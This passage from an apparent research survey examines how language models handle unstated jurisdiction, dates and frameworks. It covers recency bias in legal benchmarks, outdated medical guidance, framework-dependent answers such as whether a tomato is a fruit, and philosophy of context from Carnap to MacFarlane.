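| Older law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
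| Older law, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.2 |
| Older law, several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |

Without help, the two models got 24% to 40% of outcomes right on the questions about recent changes. Many of these questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would score higher. The researchers picked questions on which the old rule gives a different answer, so one would expect scores this low from models that consistently apply the old rule. Neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning on any of the 115 questions.

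Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of those questions and GPT-5.1 declined none. These counts are weak evidence of how cautious the models would be with ordinary users, because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. The researchers provided no texts in this setting, so strictly the models should have declined every question.

Date-filtered retrieval raised the score to 83–87%. The reasoning improved less and was fully correct in only about half the answers. So a user could get the right result with a partly wrong explanation, which matters if they have to repeat that explanation to a landlord or a court.

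The evidence for recency bias is weaker. Models working alone did badly on the older law, but that may be because they never learned its details. Prior and colleagues call their evidence on recency bias mixed.

### How date filtering works

The system needs a database that holds every version of each provision, with the dates when it was in force. It then works as follows:

1. A simple pattern-matching rule finds the date in the question, such as 3 March 2017.
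2. The system removes every version that was not in force on that date. If a version was in force from s to e, it stays only if s ≤ d ≤ e, where d is the date in the question.
3. The model names the statute that the question is about.
4. The system searches the remaining provisions of that statute, or the model picks some from its table of contents.
5. The model reads the full text of those provisions and answers.

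For the blood sample, step 2 removes the version of section 81a that took effect on 24 August 2017. The model does not receive that text, so it is much less likely to apply it. When Prior and colleagues switched the filter off for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially. The two ways of choosing provisions scored about the same, which suggests that having the right version matters more than how the system searches.

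Every question in the test contained a date, which makes the first step easier than it would be with real users. The pattern-matching rule finds no date in "my landlord gave me notice last spring" and too many in a question that mentions three. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Chinese law that uses a language model for this step. The model turns references to time into standard dates, and the system then searches all past versions of 16 major statutes.

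Huang and colleagues point out that reading dates perfectly would not be enough, because the system must also determine which date matters legally. In the Rostock case, a filter set to the day of the blood sample would have removed the version that the court applied. The assistant should name the date it used, just as it should name the country it assumed.

### Why web search favoured recent law

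Web search raised Claude Opus 4.5's scores on older law a lot, barely raised DeepSeek's, and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. Prior and colleagues divided the questions about older law at October 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions about events after that date than on questions about earlier events. No other setting showed a statistically significant difference between the two periods.

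All of these questions require a version that has since been replaced, so search did worse the older the events were. Prior and colleagues think search tools favour fresh pages and so return too many current versions. They cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which language models ranked the same passages higher when they carried a newer date.

The search queries may also be part of the cause. Fan and colleagues found that AI agents rarely include a date when they search for law. Someone who searches for "section 81a blood sample" without a year will mostly find today's rule. In Germany the old text is also harder to find, because the state offers no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues had to use a private website, buzer.de.

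### Old and new law in Chinese courts

Huang and colleagues test recency bias more clearly by giving the same models cases under both old and new law. Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the Civil Code in half of them and the older statutes in the other half. The models receive the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and must name the provisions that apply.

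The score compares the model's list of provisions with the court's:

score = provisions named correctly, in the right version ÷ all provisions named by the model or the court

If the court cited two articles and the model named one of them plus an irrelevant one, the model would score one third. The researchers ran each model four times, on 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases per run, so the results come from a small sample of the judgments.

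In their main reasoning settings, all nine models scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 84% and 14%. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from citing the Civil Code where older law applied, and at most 14% came from the reverse. This is strong evidence of recency bias. A test made up mostly of recent cases could hide this bias, since a model that always cited the Civil Code would do well on it.

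### Knowing a rule and using it

Huang and colleagues tested separately whether the models knew the old statutes and the rules on retroactivity, since a gap in either could explain the failures. The models got 88% to 100% right on 50 questions about whether a given provision came from the Civil Code or an older statute. All scored above 80% on 16 questions about whether old or new law governs a described situation.

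These questions were much easier than the cases. Each of the 50 offered two options, so guessing would give 50%. One of the 16 includes the facts that the events happened before the Code took effect and that no exception applies, which almost gives the answer away. The results show that the models can recognise the right rule when a question draws attention to timing, but a real case contains no such cue.

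The researchers then added a reminder to the models' instructions. In the short version, they told the models to pay attention to when events happened, the law's effect over time and retroactivity. In a longer version, they also explained non-retroactivity and its main exceptions. The table shows some of the models' percentage scores on old-law cases.

| Model and setting | No reminder | Short reminder | Longer reminder |
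|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 8.2 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 9.2 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning | 8.0 | 33.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 2.8 | 38.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 29.2 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 1.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 |

The short reminder raised GPT-5.4's score more than fivefold even though it contains no legal rule, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed and failed to use it. A lawyer might make the same kind of mistake by answering from memory without checking when the events took place.

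The reminder mostly helped models that reason at length before answering. Most models that answer directly gained little, and Qwen3-30B got worse. In four models that the researchers ran on their own computers, the reminder also made the next word less predictable where the reasoning mentioned statutes or their effect over time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models normally settle on the new law too quickly.

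Claude Opus 4.6 is the main exception among the reasoning models. It passed both knowledge tests, but even the longer reminder raised its score only to 15.6%. Without a reminder, its score stayed between 1.4% and 2.6% at every reasoning effort level. It is unclear why. A company that relies on a reminder should test it on the model it uses.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28% to 32% on old-law cases without any reminder, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33% to 41% when it reasoned first. Both scored at least 67% on new-law cases.

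Some of the improvement on old law may come with worse performance on new law. When GPT-5.6 Luna used more reasoning, its old-law score rose from 3% to 36%, but its new-law score fell from 80% to 61%. Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases, so they can't rule out that a reminder simply makes models choose old law more often. Testing the same reminders on new-law cases would settle this.

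### Can models keep track of versions?

A model also has to know which version was in force on a given date. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested eight models on this for Chinese statutes, in three ways:

- give the date when a version took effect;
- name the version in force on a given date;
- say whether a given version was in force on a given date.

Naming the version was the hardest part. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on scored best, at 60.6%, and GPT-5.4 scored about 59% to 60%. On average, 85% of the errors had the right statute but the wrong version. In many of its errors, GPT-5.4 left out the version label, such as "2009 Amendment". The test treated an unlabeled answer as the original version, so GPT-5.4's score may understate its ability to identify the right one.

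The yes-or-no questions were easier, at least for models that reasoned first. GPT-5.4 scored 67% without reasoning and 91% with it, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 64% without and 93% with.

These results qualify the conclusion that models have the knowledge but fail to use it. Models can recognise an old provision when shown it, but often can't recall which version applied on a particular day. In those cases, a database of past versions will supply the right one, which a reminder to check the date can't do.

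GPT-5.4 put events from court cases in the right order 98% of the time and counted the days between two events equally well, so difficulty with dates in general is not the cause.

### Medical advice that changed

Medicine has no principle of non-retroactivity, so a patient who asks about treatment today wants the best current evidence, regardless of when they fell ill. Older guidelines still matter for some questions, such as whether a doctor acted properly in 2018. If a new trial shows that a drug doesn't work, the drug didn't work before the trial either, whereas an old legal rule was correct until the legislature changed it.

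*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) looks for outdated medical knowledge in eight models released between 2023 and early 2025. It uses reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses all the available studies on a medical question and often updates its conclusions. The verdict had changed on 512 of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and these 512 make up the MedChangeQA dataset. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the evidence suggested that they may help, though perhaps only slightly.

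The models had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers. Vladika and colleagues interpret this as reliance on outdated knowledge, but with three possible verdicts, random guessing would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly more often than the new ones, while Llama 3.3 matched the new ones clearly more often. The models did badly on these questions, but the results are only weak evidence of a bias towards outdated answers.

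In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from clinical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%.

On questions about what an earlier guideline had recommended, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidelines. These questions named the year, so the models did not have to work out which period mattered. They either couldn't recall the older advice or couldn't match it to the right year. One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on older guidelines from 38% to 52%, but another lowered its accuracy on current ones from 80% to 77%.

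Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping sharply at the knowledge cutoff. This is likely because older findings have had more time to spread. Vladika and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, and found that older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than recent ones. An assistant may therefore give outdated advice even about something that changed well before its cutoff.

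Giving a model the new guideline helps but doesn't guarantee a complete answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

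In most of these failures, the answer left something out, such as which patients the new advice covers, or stated the recommendation too strongly or too weakly. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced that to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The reminder in the Chinese court cases worked better because the problem there was choosing between two versions, whereas here the model had usually chosen the right version already.

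## What should an assistant say when disciplines or conventions give different answers?

Some questions have different answers even within one country at one time. A botanist and a cook can disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit because they use different frameworks. When a user doesn't specify a framework, an assistant has to choose one, and the user's location and the date seldom help.

### Four cases

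What do the angles of a triangle add up to? On a flat surface, the answer is 180 degrees. On a sphere it is always more, by an amount that grows with the triangle:

sum = 180° + 720° × (area of the triangle ÷ area of the sphere)

A triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the pole covers an eighth of the globe, so its angles add up to 270 degrees. The angles of a triangle the size of France exceed 180 degrees by only about 0.8 of a degree, and those of one the size of a garden by far too little to measure. "180 degrees" is therefore a good enough answer for a pupil doing homework or a gardener laying a patio, but someone who writes navigation software needs the formula for triangles on a sphere.

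Botanists call a tomato a fruit because it grows from the flower's ovary and holds the seeds. American customs officers taxed it as a vegetable under the Tariff Act of 1883, which put a 10% duty on imported vegetables but none on fruit. The Nix family, who imported tomatoes through New York, sued the port's collector, Edward Hedden, to get their money back. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893* describes their botanical case as airtight, but the US Supreme Court ruled against them in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893).

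Pluto was a planet until August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union, the body that names objects in space, adopted a new definition. It requires a planet in the solar system to orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and have cleared its orbital region of other objects. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its region with many other icy bodies. Some planetary scientists still prefer a definition based on an object's own properties, under which Pluto is a planet. Asked whether Pluto is a planet, an assistant can answer, "No, astronomers have classed it as a dwarf planet since 2006", which gives the framework and the date in a few words.

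The diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) depends on whether a clinician uses ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, or DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. Under both, a patient must relive the traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. DSM-5 also requires negative changes in thinking or mood, such as lasting guilt. ICD-11 doesn't, but it is stricter about reliving. The event must seem to be happening again, whereas under DSM-5 ordinary unwanted memories are enough.

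*PTSD or not PTSD?* applied the DSM-5 and ICD-11 criteria for PTSD to young survivors of the 2011 attacks in Norway. At the first assessment, 26 survivors met both sets of criteria, 10 met only the DSM-5 criteria and 9 met only the ICD-11 criteria. So 42% of the 45 who met either set met only one. The table also includes two groups of Chinese adolescents from *A comparison of ICD-11 and DSM-5 criteria of PTSD*, one group from *Posttraumatic stress disorder in disaster-exposed youth*, and two from *Does size really matter?*.

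| Group | Met both | DSM-5 only | ICD-11 only | Met only one, as a share of those who met either | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors of the Norway attacks | 26 | 10 | 9 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Chinese adolescents after an earthquake | 47 | 17 | 6 | 33% | 0.79 |
| Chinese vocational school pupils | 51 | 18 | 18 | 41% | 0.70 |
| Young people after a disaster | 16 | 0 | 20 | 56% | 0.55 |
| University sample | about 270 | 270 | 32 | 53% | 0.60 |
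| Chronic pain patients | 57 | 26 | 30 | 50% | 0.60 |

In the earthquake group, the two manuals gave the same result for 98% of the adolescents, mainly because most met neither set of criteria. More people met the DSM-5 criteria in the university sample, but more met the ICD-11 criteria after the disaster, so an assistant can't simply tell users that one manual is stricter. The Norwegian study and *Does size really matter?* used the proposed version of ICD-11, so their exact numbers may not hold for the final version.

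Suppose a woman says one clinic told her she has PTSD and another told her she doesn't. The assistant should explain that both clinics may have applied their manuals correctly. If she needs the diagnosis for an insurance claim, the assistant should tell her to check which manual the insurer uses.

### Questions inside a framework and questions about it

Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) distinguishes two kinds of question that are easy to confuse. People can answer the first kind, internal questions, by the rules of a framework they already use. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is internal to everyday talk about physical things, and people answer it by looking. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to arithmetic, and people answer it by proof.

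An external question, such as whether numbers really exist, is about the framework as a whole. Carnap thought philosophers had never given that question a clear meaning. He thought the sensible question was the practical one of whether to adopt the language of numbers. The answer is a matter of degree and depends on how efficient, fruitful and simple that language is for the purpose at hand.

Carnap had very general frameworks in mind, but his distinction between internal and external questions also applies to smaller cases. Astronomers can use telescopes to settle the internal question of whether Pluto meets the 2006 definition of a planet. The answer to the external question, whether they should define planets that way, depends on what they want to use the word for.

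W. V. Quine (1951) rejected the division in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, partly on technical grounds. If a logical language reserves special letters for numbers, "Are there numbers?" covers everything those letters can stand for, so it looks like a question about a whole framework. If the language uses one set of letters for everything, the question has the same form as "Are there black swans?" Logicians can switch between the two notations without changing anything important, so Quine thought little could depend on the difference.

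Quine's deeper objection is that Carnap needs a sharp line between statements true because of what words mean and statements true because of how the world is, and Quine denied that such a line exists. He argued that experience confirms or undermines science as a whole, including its logic and mathematics. He agreed that choosing a framework is a matter of convenience, but only if choosing any scientific hypothesis is too.

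The history of Pluto gives Quine some support. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body about as large as Pluto, and then reopened the definition of a planet. If Pluto was a planet, Eris had a good claim to be one too, and other bodies would probably follow. The vote on the definition was a choice, but a factual discovery was a large part of the reason for it.

Huw Price replies in *Carnap, Quine and the Fate of Metaphysics* that Quine blurs Carnap's distinction without bringing back the kind of question Carnap ruled out, such as whether there really are any numbers, once we agree that it's useful to talk about them. Even if Quine is right that all judgements are partly practical, there is still no standpoint outside every framework from which to answer such a question.

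Price then redraws the distinction in terms of use. A question is internal if people must use the framework's concepts to ask it. People can also study the framework from outside, as an anthropologist studies a custom, and judge what it does for those who follow it. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, also argues that Quine's criticisms do not affect Carnap's central points.

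The distinction is still useful in practice, even without the sharp line that Quine attacked. An assistant only needs to tell whether a user wants an answer by the rules of a framework or an opinion of the framework itself, and the user's wording often makes that plain. Quine's argument is also useful because it implies that evidence can count against a framework. None of this requires relativism, the view that truth itself varies with a point of view.

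### How purpose selects the framework

An importer, a cook and a botanist can all ask "Is a tomato a fruit?" The importer wants to know what duty to pay, the cook whether it belongs in a dessert, and the botanist which part of the plant it is. Once the assistant knows what the user is doing, usually only one framework makes sense.

The US Supreme Court reasoned in much this way when it asked whether tomatoes "considered as provisions" were vegetables or fruit within the meaning of the Tariff Act, a question that already treated them as food. Witnesses testified that traders gave the two words no special meaning, so the Court turned to ordinary usage and noted that people eat tomatoes at dinner with soup, fish or meat, and not as dessert. The justices didn't dispute that tomatoes are botanically fruit, but the botanical classification didn't settle what Congress had meant to tax.

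An assistant could first look for the activity behind the question, then check whether that activity has its own definition, and fall back on ordinary usage if it doesn't. If a user asks whether a tomato is a fruit while filling in an American customs form, the relevant definition is in the current tariff schedule, which still lists fresh tomatoes among the vegetables. If the conversation gives no hint of a purpose, the assistant can say, "It's a fruit botanically and a vegetable in cooking," which is shorter than a clarifying question and probably more interesting.

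Sometimes another person or institution has already chosen the framework. If an insurer's policy defines PTSD by DSM-5, that definition applies to the claim even if the user or the assistant thinks ICD-11 is better.

Knowing the user's purpose helps less when people dispute the standard behind a word. A hiring manager who asks which applicants are "qualified" has an obvious purpose, but colleagues may disagree about what the job requires. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model settling on one reading of such a word. They worry that people then lose the chance to argue about the standard, and that shared concepts may gradually change as a result. Their account is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. In the hiring case, the assistant can at least list the criteria it used so the manager can change them.

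Researchers leave out definitions too. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews papers that used language models to label text. One prompt had the model answer 1 if a text was offensive and 0 if it wasn't, without defining "offensive". Only three of the papers put a detailed definition in the prompt, and seven gave a dictionary-style one. But in an experiment the review cites, detailed definitions sometimes made the models' labels worse.

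### Answering within a framework without endorsing it

A teacher can explain what Stoics believed about fate without being a Stoic. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, applies the same idea. It rules out even white lies, but does not count it as deception when Claude "answers questions accurately within a framework whose presumption is clear from context".

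Askell and colleagues give the example of tarot. If a user asks what a card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can still ask what Claude thinks about that. The explanation is a sincere statement, and it is true provided that the user understands it as describing what the card means within tarot. Askell and colleagues deal separately with performative assertions, such as lines in a role-play, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views.

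Astrology shows where that understanding can fail. A user asks for the star sign of someone born on 10 April. A Western astrologer would say Aries and an Indian one would say Pisces, because they mark out the zodiac differently. The assistant can give either answer, or both, without suggesting that the stars affect anyone's character. But if the user asks, "Mercury is retrograde, so should I put off signing my lease?", they are making a decision about a lease. The assistant can report that many astrologers advise against signing contracts then, but it should also say that there is no good evidence that Mercury makes any difference, and suggest checking the notice period. Relying on the user to ask whether astrology is valid is a weak safeguard here, because someone who believes in it has little reason to ask.

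When someone asks about religious law, the context often makes clear which religion they mean but not which school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) compiles rulings from the four main Sunni schools of Islamic law. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, and the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. A Muslim who asks about this prayer needs to know which school's ruling they are getting, but doesn't need a comment on whether Islam is true.

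*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested which school of Islamic law models assume when a question doesn't specify one. It gave 26 models 800 such questions, each offering four rulings, one correct for each school. Preferences varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. Models that performed better on the whole benchmark tended to choose more evenly among the schools.

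The statistics are hard to interpret. Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after correction for the number of models, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a significant preference. But if GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, its 35.6% share is far too high to be chance, so one of the figures may be wrong or based on fewer answers.

Balance is also a questionable goal, because a model that picks each school a quarter of the time still gives each user one school's answer without saying so, and makes it harder to predict which. The models in this test had no better option because the instructions told them to reply with a single letter. Naming the school doesn't solve every problem either. Abdelaal and colleagues found that models sometimes gave another school's ruling even when the question specified one, much as models in the CrossLex test attached legal outcomes to the wrong countries.

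An assistant should not open every answer about Islamic law with a warning that the schools differ. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions about finance, reports significant dispute on only 14.4% of its Islamic finance items. The share was 22% for zakat (obligatory charity) and 8% for riba (interest). For disputed items, the reference answers present the alternatives and the graders accept any legitimate ruling.

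Alternative medicine is the hardest of the three cases. If a user asks what homeopaths give for hay fever, the assistant can simply answer that they often give a preparation of red onion. If a user asks, "Which homeopathic remedy will stop my asthma attack?", the assistant should say that none will and that they should use their inhaler or call an ambulance. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to take care with alternative medicine, but mainly to avoid harm rather than for reasons of honesty.

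Honesty may matter more here than the constitution suggests. Elsewhere, the constitution includes misleading implication among the kinds of deception Claude should avoid. If a user asks what to take for hay fever and the assistant only names a homeopathic remedy, the user will reasonably conclude that it works. That would be misleading even if the pill were harmless. An assistant can check whether a framework is clear from context by considering whether the user would be surprised to learn that the assistant doesn't vouch for it.

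### When "it depends on the framework" hides an error

A tomato can be a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook because they classify it by different conventions. But the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, and the figure of 6,000 years, reached by adding up the generations in the Bible, is false. If an assistant was asked the Earth's age and replied "It depends on your framework", it would be treating a false answer as an alternative convention.

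An assistant can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the framework answers the user's question or a different one. Someone who asks how old the Earth is normally wants to know how long ago the planet formed. Geologists answer that by measuring radioactive decay in rocks and meteorites. Adding up the generations in a text shows only what the text implies. Someone who gives 6,000 years as the planet's actual age is answering the geologists' question, and the evidence from the rocks shows that they are wrong.

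Restating each answer without the disputed word helps show whether the answers conflict. A botanist who calls a tomato a fruit means that it grows from the flower's ovary, and a cook who calls it a vegetable means that people eat it with the main course. Both statements are true, and the botanist and the cook would accept both. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet also agree about its shape and orbit. But Earth can't have formed both 4.5 billion years ago and 6,000 years ago. Askell and colleagues count deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", and "it depends" would often be such an answer to a question about Earth's age.

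Respected frameworks can fail the test too. Suppose a man who hasn't slept properly since a car crash asks, "Do I have PTSD?" because he wants to know whether to get help. If the assistant only counts his symptoms against DSM-5, it doesn't address that concern. He could fall one symptom short and still need treatment, so the assistant should tell him that poor sleep since the crash is reason enough to see a doctor.

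The test depends on knowing what the user wants, which isn't always obvious. A teacher preparing a lesson on the history of creationism may well want the figure of 6,000 years for the Earth's age. The assistant can attribute the figure by saying "Many young-Earth creationists put the Earth's age at about 6,000 years", which is true whatever the reader believes.

### Do models notice when a definition is missing?

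Researchers have measured dependence on frameworks much less than dependence on place or time. Abdelaal and colleagues came closest to the national audits, but they covered one religion and forced a choice. Nobody appears to have asked models a broad set of everyday questions that don't specify a framework and recorded which one the models assumed. More evidence exists on the narrower problem of documents that give a familiar word a special meaning.

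*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly if it saw only the reporting clause and correctly if it also saw the definition.

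Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to control what the models could know, then asked multiple-choice questions about the terms. The table shows how often two models answered wrongly without the definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

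Familiar words caused more errors than invented ones, probably because the models defaulted to the usual meaning. Many of these errors were unavoidable, since a human reader without the definition would make them too. More worryingly, the models gave little sign of doubt. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek the same questions ten more times, it repeated 41% of its original errors identically every time. For redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. An assistant therefore can't rely on feeling unsure to know when to look for a definition.

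Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to write its own explanation of the word before answering raised it only to 71%. In real contracts, supplying the definition fixed only about half the errors, although some of those answer keys may be wrong. A language model wrote them, and when two other models checked a sample of 20, both agreed with only 13.

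Models tend to use a definition once they have one. GPT-6 Astra followed a stated new meaning on 99.8% of a separate set of human-written questions, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tests this in translation by telling models that a word has an unusual meaning. They adopted that meaning 75% of the time when the prompt said the word "means" this, and 57% of the time when it said the word "may mean" this. Models often used the supplied meaning even when the instructions told them to ignore it. A user who mentions a framework in passing may therefore get an answer based on it without having asked for one.

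Asking for simple language can also make an assistant leave out alternatives. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define English words with several meanings, such as "bat". They counted a response as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked for the context. Between 69% and 84% of ordinary definitions were complete, compared with 22% to 44% in simple language and 1% to 16% when the prompt asked for an explanation for a five-year-old. The study tested ambiguous words rather than competing frameworks, and the models are old, but a child who asks whether a tomato is a fruit could easily be given only one answer. Adding a reminder that some words have more than one meaning raised Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete answers for five-year-olds by 51 percentage points.

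When an assistant names the framework behind its answer, it has to name the right one. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) checked whether models gave reliable titles for the medical guidelines they cited. No model, including GPT-5, scored above 60% for any country, region or international body. A patient who wants to check the advice may therefore search for a guideline that doesn't exist.

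Benchmarks can discourage models from mentioning conventions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for faulty answer keys in seven benchmarks by finding questions that stronger models got "wrong" more often than weaker ones did. For some of these questions, the correct answer depended on a convention, but the benchmark still marked only one option as correct. A model could score the point only by picking the convention that the question's writer had in mind.

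## What do philosophers say fixes the context, and how sure must a speaker be?

When a speaker leaves out the country, the date or the convention, the listener usually fills it in. Philosophers of language disagree about whose situation supplies the missing detail. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, disagree about a separate question, which is how much evidence people need before they state something flatly. Both questions matter when an assistant replies "Yes, that's legal". Whether the reply is true depends on which country's law applies, and the assistant needs good enough grounds for thinking it has the right country.

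### Where a sentence gets its place and time

Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, distinguished two things that people tend to call context. The context of use is the situation in which someone speaks, including the speaker, time and place. The circumstance of evaluation is the situation, real or imagined, against which we check what they said. If Kari says in Oslo, "In ten years, everyone who lives here now will have left", we check how things stand ten years later, but "here" and "now" still refer to Oslo and the time she spoke.

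Kaplan concluded that such sentences have two kinds of meaning, which work in sequence:

- character: context of use → content
- content: circumstance of evaluation → true or false

The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Content is what a particular speaker says. Two people who say "I was insulted yesterday" follow the same rule but say different things.

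A place can enter when context fixes the content of a sentence, or later, when we check whether that content is true. In "The drinking age here is 18", it enters at the first step, because "here" picks out a particular country. Kaplan thought "It is raining" worked differently. Its content seems neutral between places, so we can ask whether that same content would be true in Pakistan, and a place enters only at the second step. Adding "here" and "now" builds the place and time into the content.

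A footnote in *Demonstratives* discusses recorded messages. When a caller hears "I am not here now" on an answering machine, "now" means the time of playback, not of recording. Similarly, someone who saves an assistant's answer, "The limit is now 50 milligrams", and rereads it two years later will probably take "now" to mean the day they are reading it, a mistake that including a date in the answer would prevent.

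### Perry and the unspoken place

John Perry's "Thought without Representation" (1986) uses the same sentence about rain to argue for a different view. When Perry's son looks out of a window in Palo Alto and says "It is raining", he says something about Palo Alto, although no word in the sentence stands for the town. Perry calls the town an unarticulated constituent of what his son says.

Perry also imagines Z-land, an isolated place whose inhabitants never travel and never hear about the weather elsewhere. They don't need to mention Z-land in their weather reports, or even think of it, because the reports are always about Z-land. Many people who ask an assistant about the drinking age take their country for granted in the same way.

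*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* defends a view closer to Kaplan's, on which "It's raining" means only that it is raining at a certain time, with no place included. Hearers look for a place because of their interests, since where it rains determines whether they get wet. The two sides disagree about whether the place is part of what the speaker said or of what the hearer works out, but an assistant has to find it either way.

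### MacFarlane and the person who judges

Kaplan and Perry start from the person speaking. MacFarlane's *Making sense of relative truth* (2005) adds the context of assessment, the situation of someone who judges what the speaker said. His example is the claim that Helen was beautiful at the beginning of the Trojan War. An absolutist judges the claim by the one true standard of beauty, and a contextualist by the speaker's standard. A relativist judges it by the standard of whoever is assessing it, so a Trojan and a modern reader could disagree about the same claim and each be right from their own position.

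MacFarlane explains "true from a position" by describing what people commit themselves to when they assert something. They commit to withdrawing the claim if someone shows it to be untrue, and perhaps also to defending it when challenged and accepting responsibility if others rely on it and it proves untrue. If the claim is relative in MacFarlane's sense, the speaker has to withdraw it when it is untrue by the standards they hold at the time of the challenge. Someone who said "Liquorice is delicious" at ten and hates it at forty would have to take it back.

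MacFarlane rejected letting each challenger's standards determine whether a speaker must withdraw a claim, because a speaker who withdrew some claims to suit one challenger and others to suit another could end up with claims that together reflected nobody's point of view. In *Relative Correctness*, Marques argues that even the version MacFarlane chose makes no sense as a practice for rational and sincere speakers.

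### "This is legal" across a border

Suppose Aroha in Auckland is on a video call with Tom in Sydney. She points to the still in her kitchen, where she makes gin for herself, and says "This is legal." New Zealand lets people distil spirits at home for their own use, but Australia requires a licence.

If "this" means the batch on the screen, New Zealand law applies wherever the listener is, because the batch is in Auckland. But if "this" means distilling at home in general, it is unclear which law applies.

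| Account | What Aroha says | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The place is an unspoken part of what she says (Perry) | Home distilling is legal in New Zealand | Yes, and Tom should agree |
| What she says is neutral, and the speaker's place decides | Home distilling is legal, with no country included | Yes, because she said it in New Zealand |
| What she says is neutral, and the assessor's place decides (relativism) | The same | True when Aroha assesses it, false when Tom does |

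The middle row applies an idea from MacFarlane's *Semantic Minimalism and Nonindexical Contextualism* about sentences such as "Chiara is tall". On this view, a speaker expresses the same proposition each time they say the sentence, but whether that proposition is true depends on the context in which they say it.

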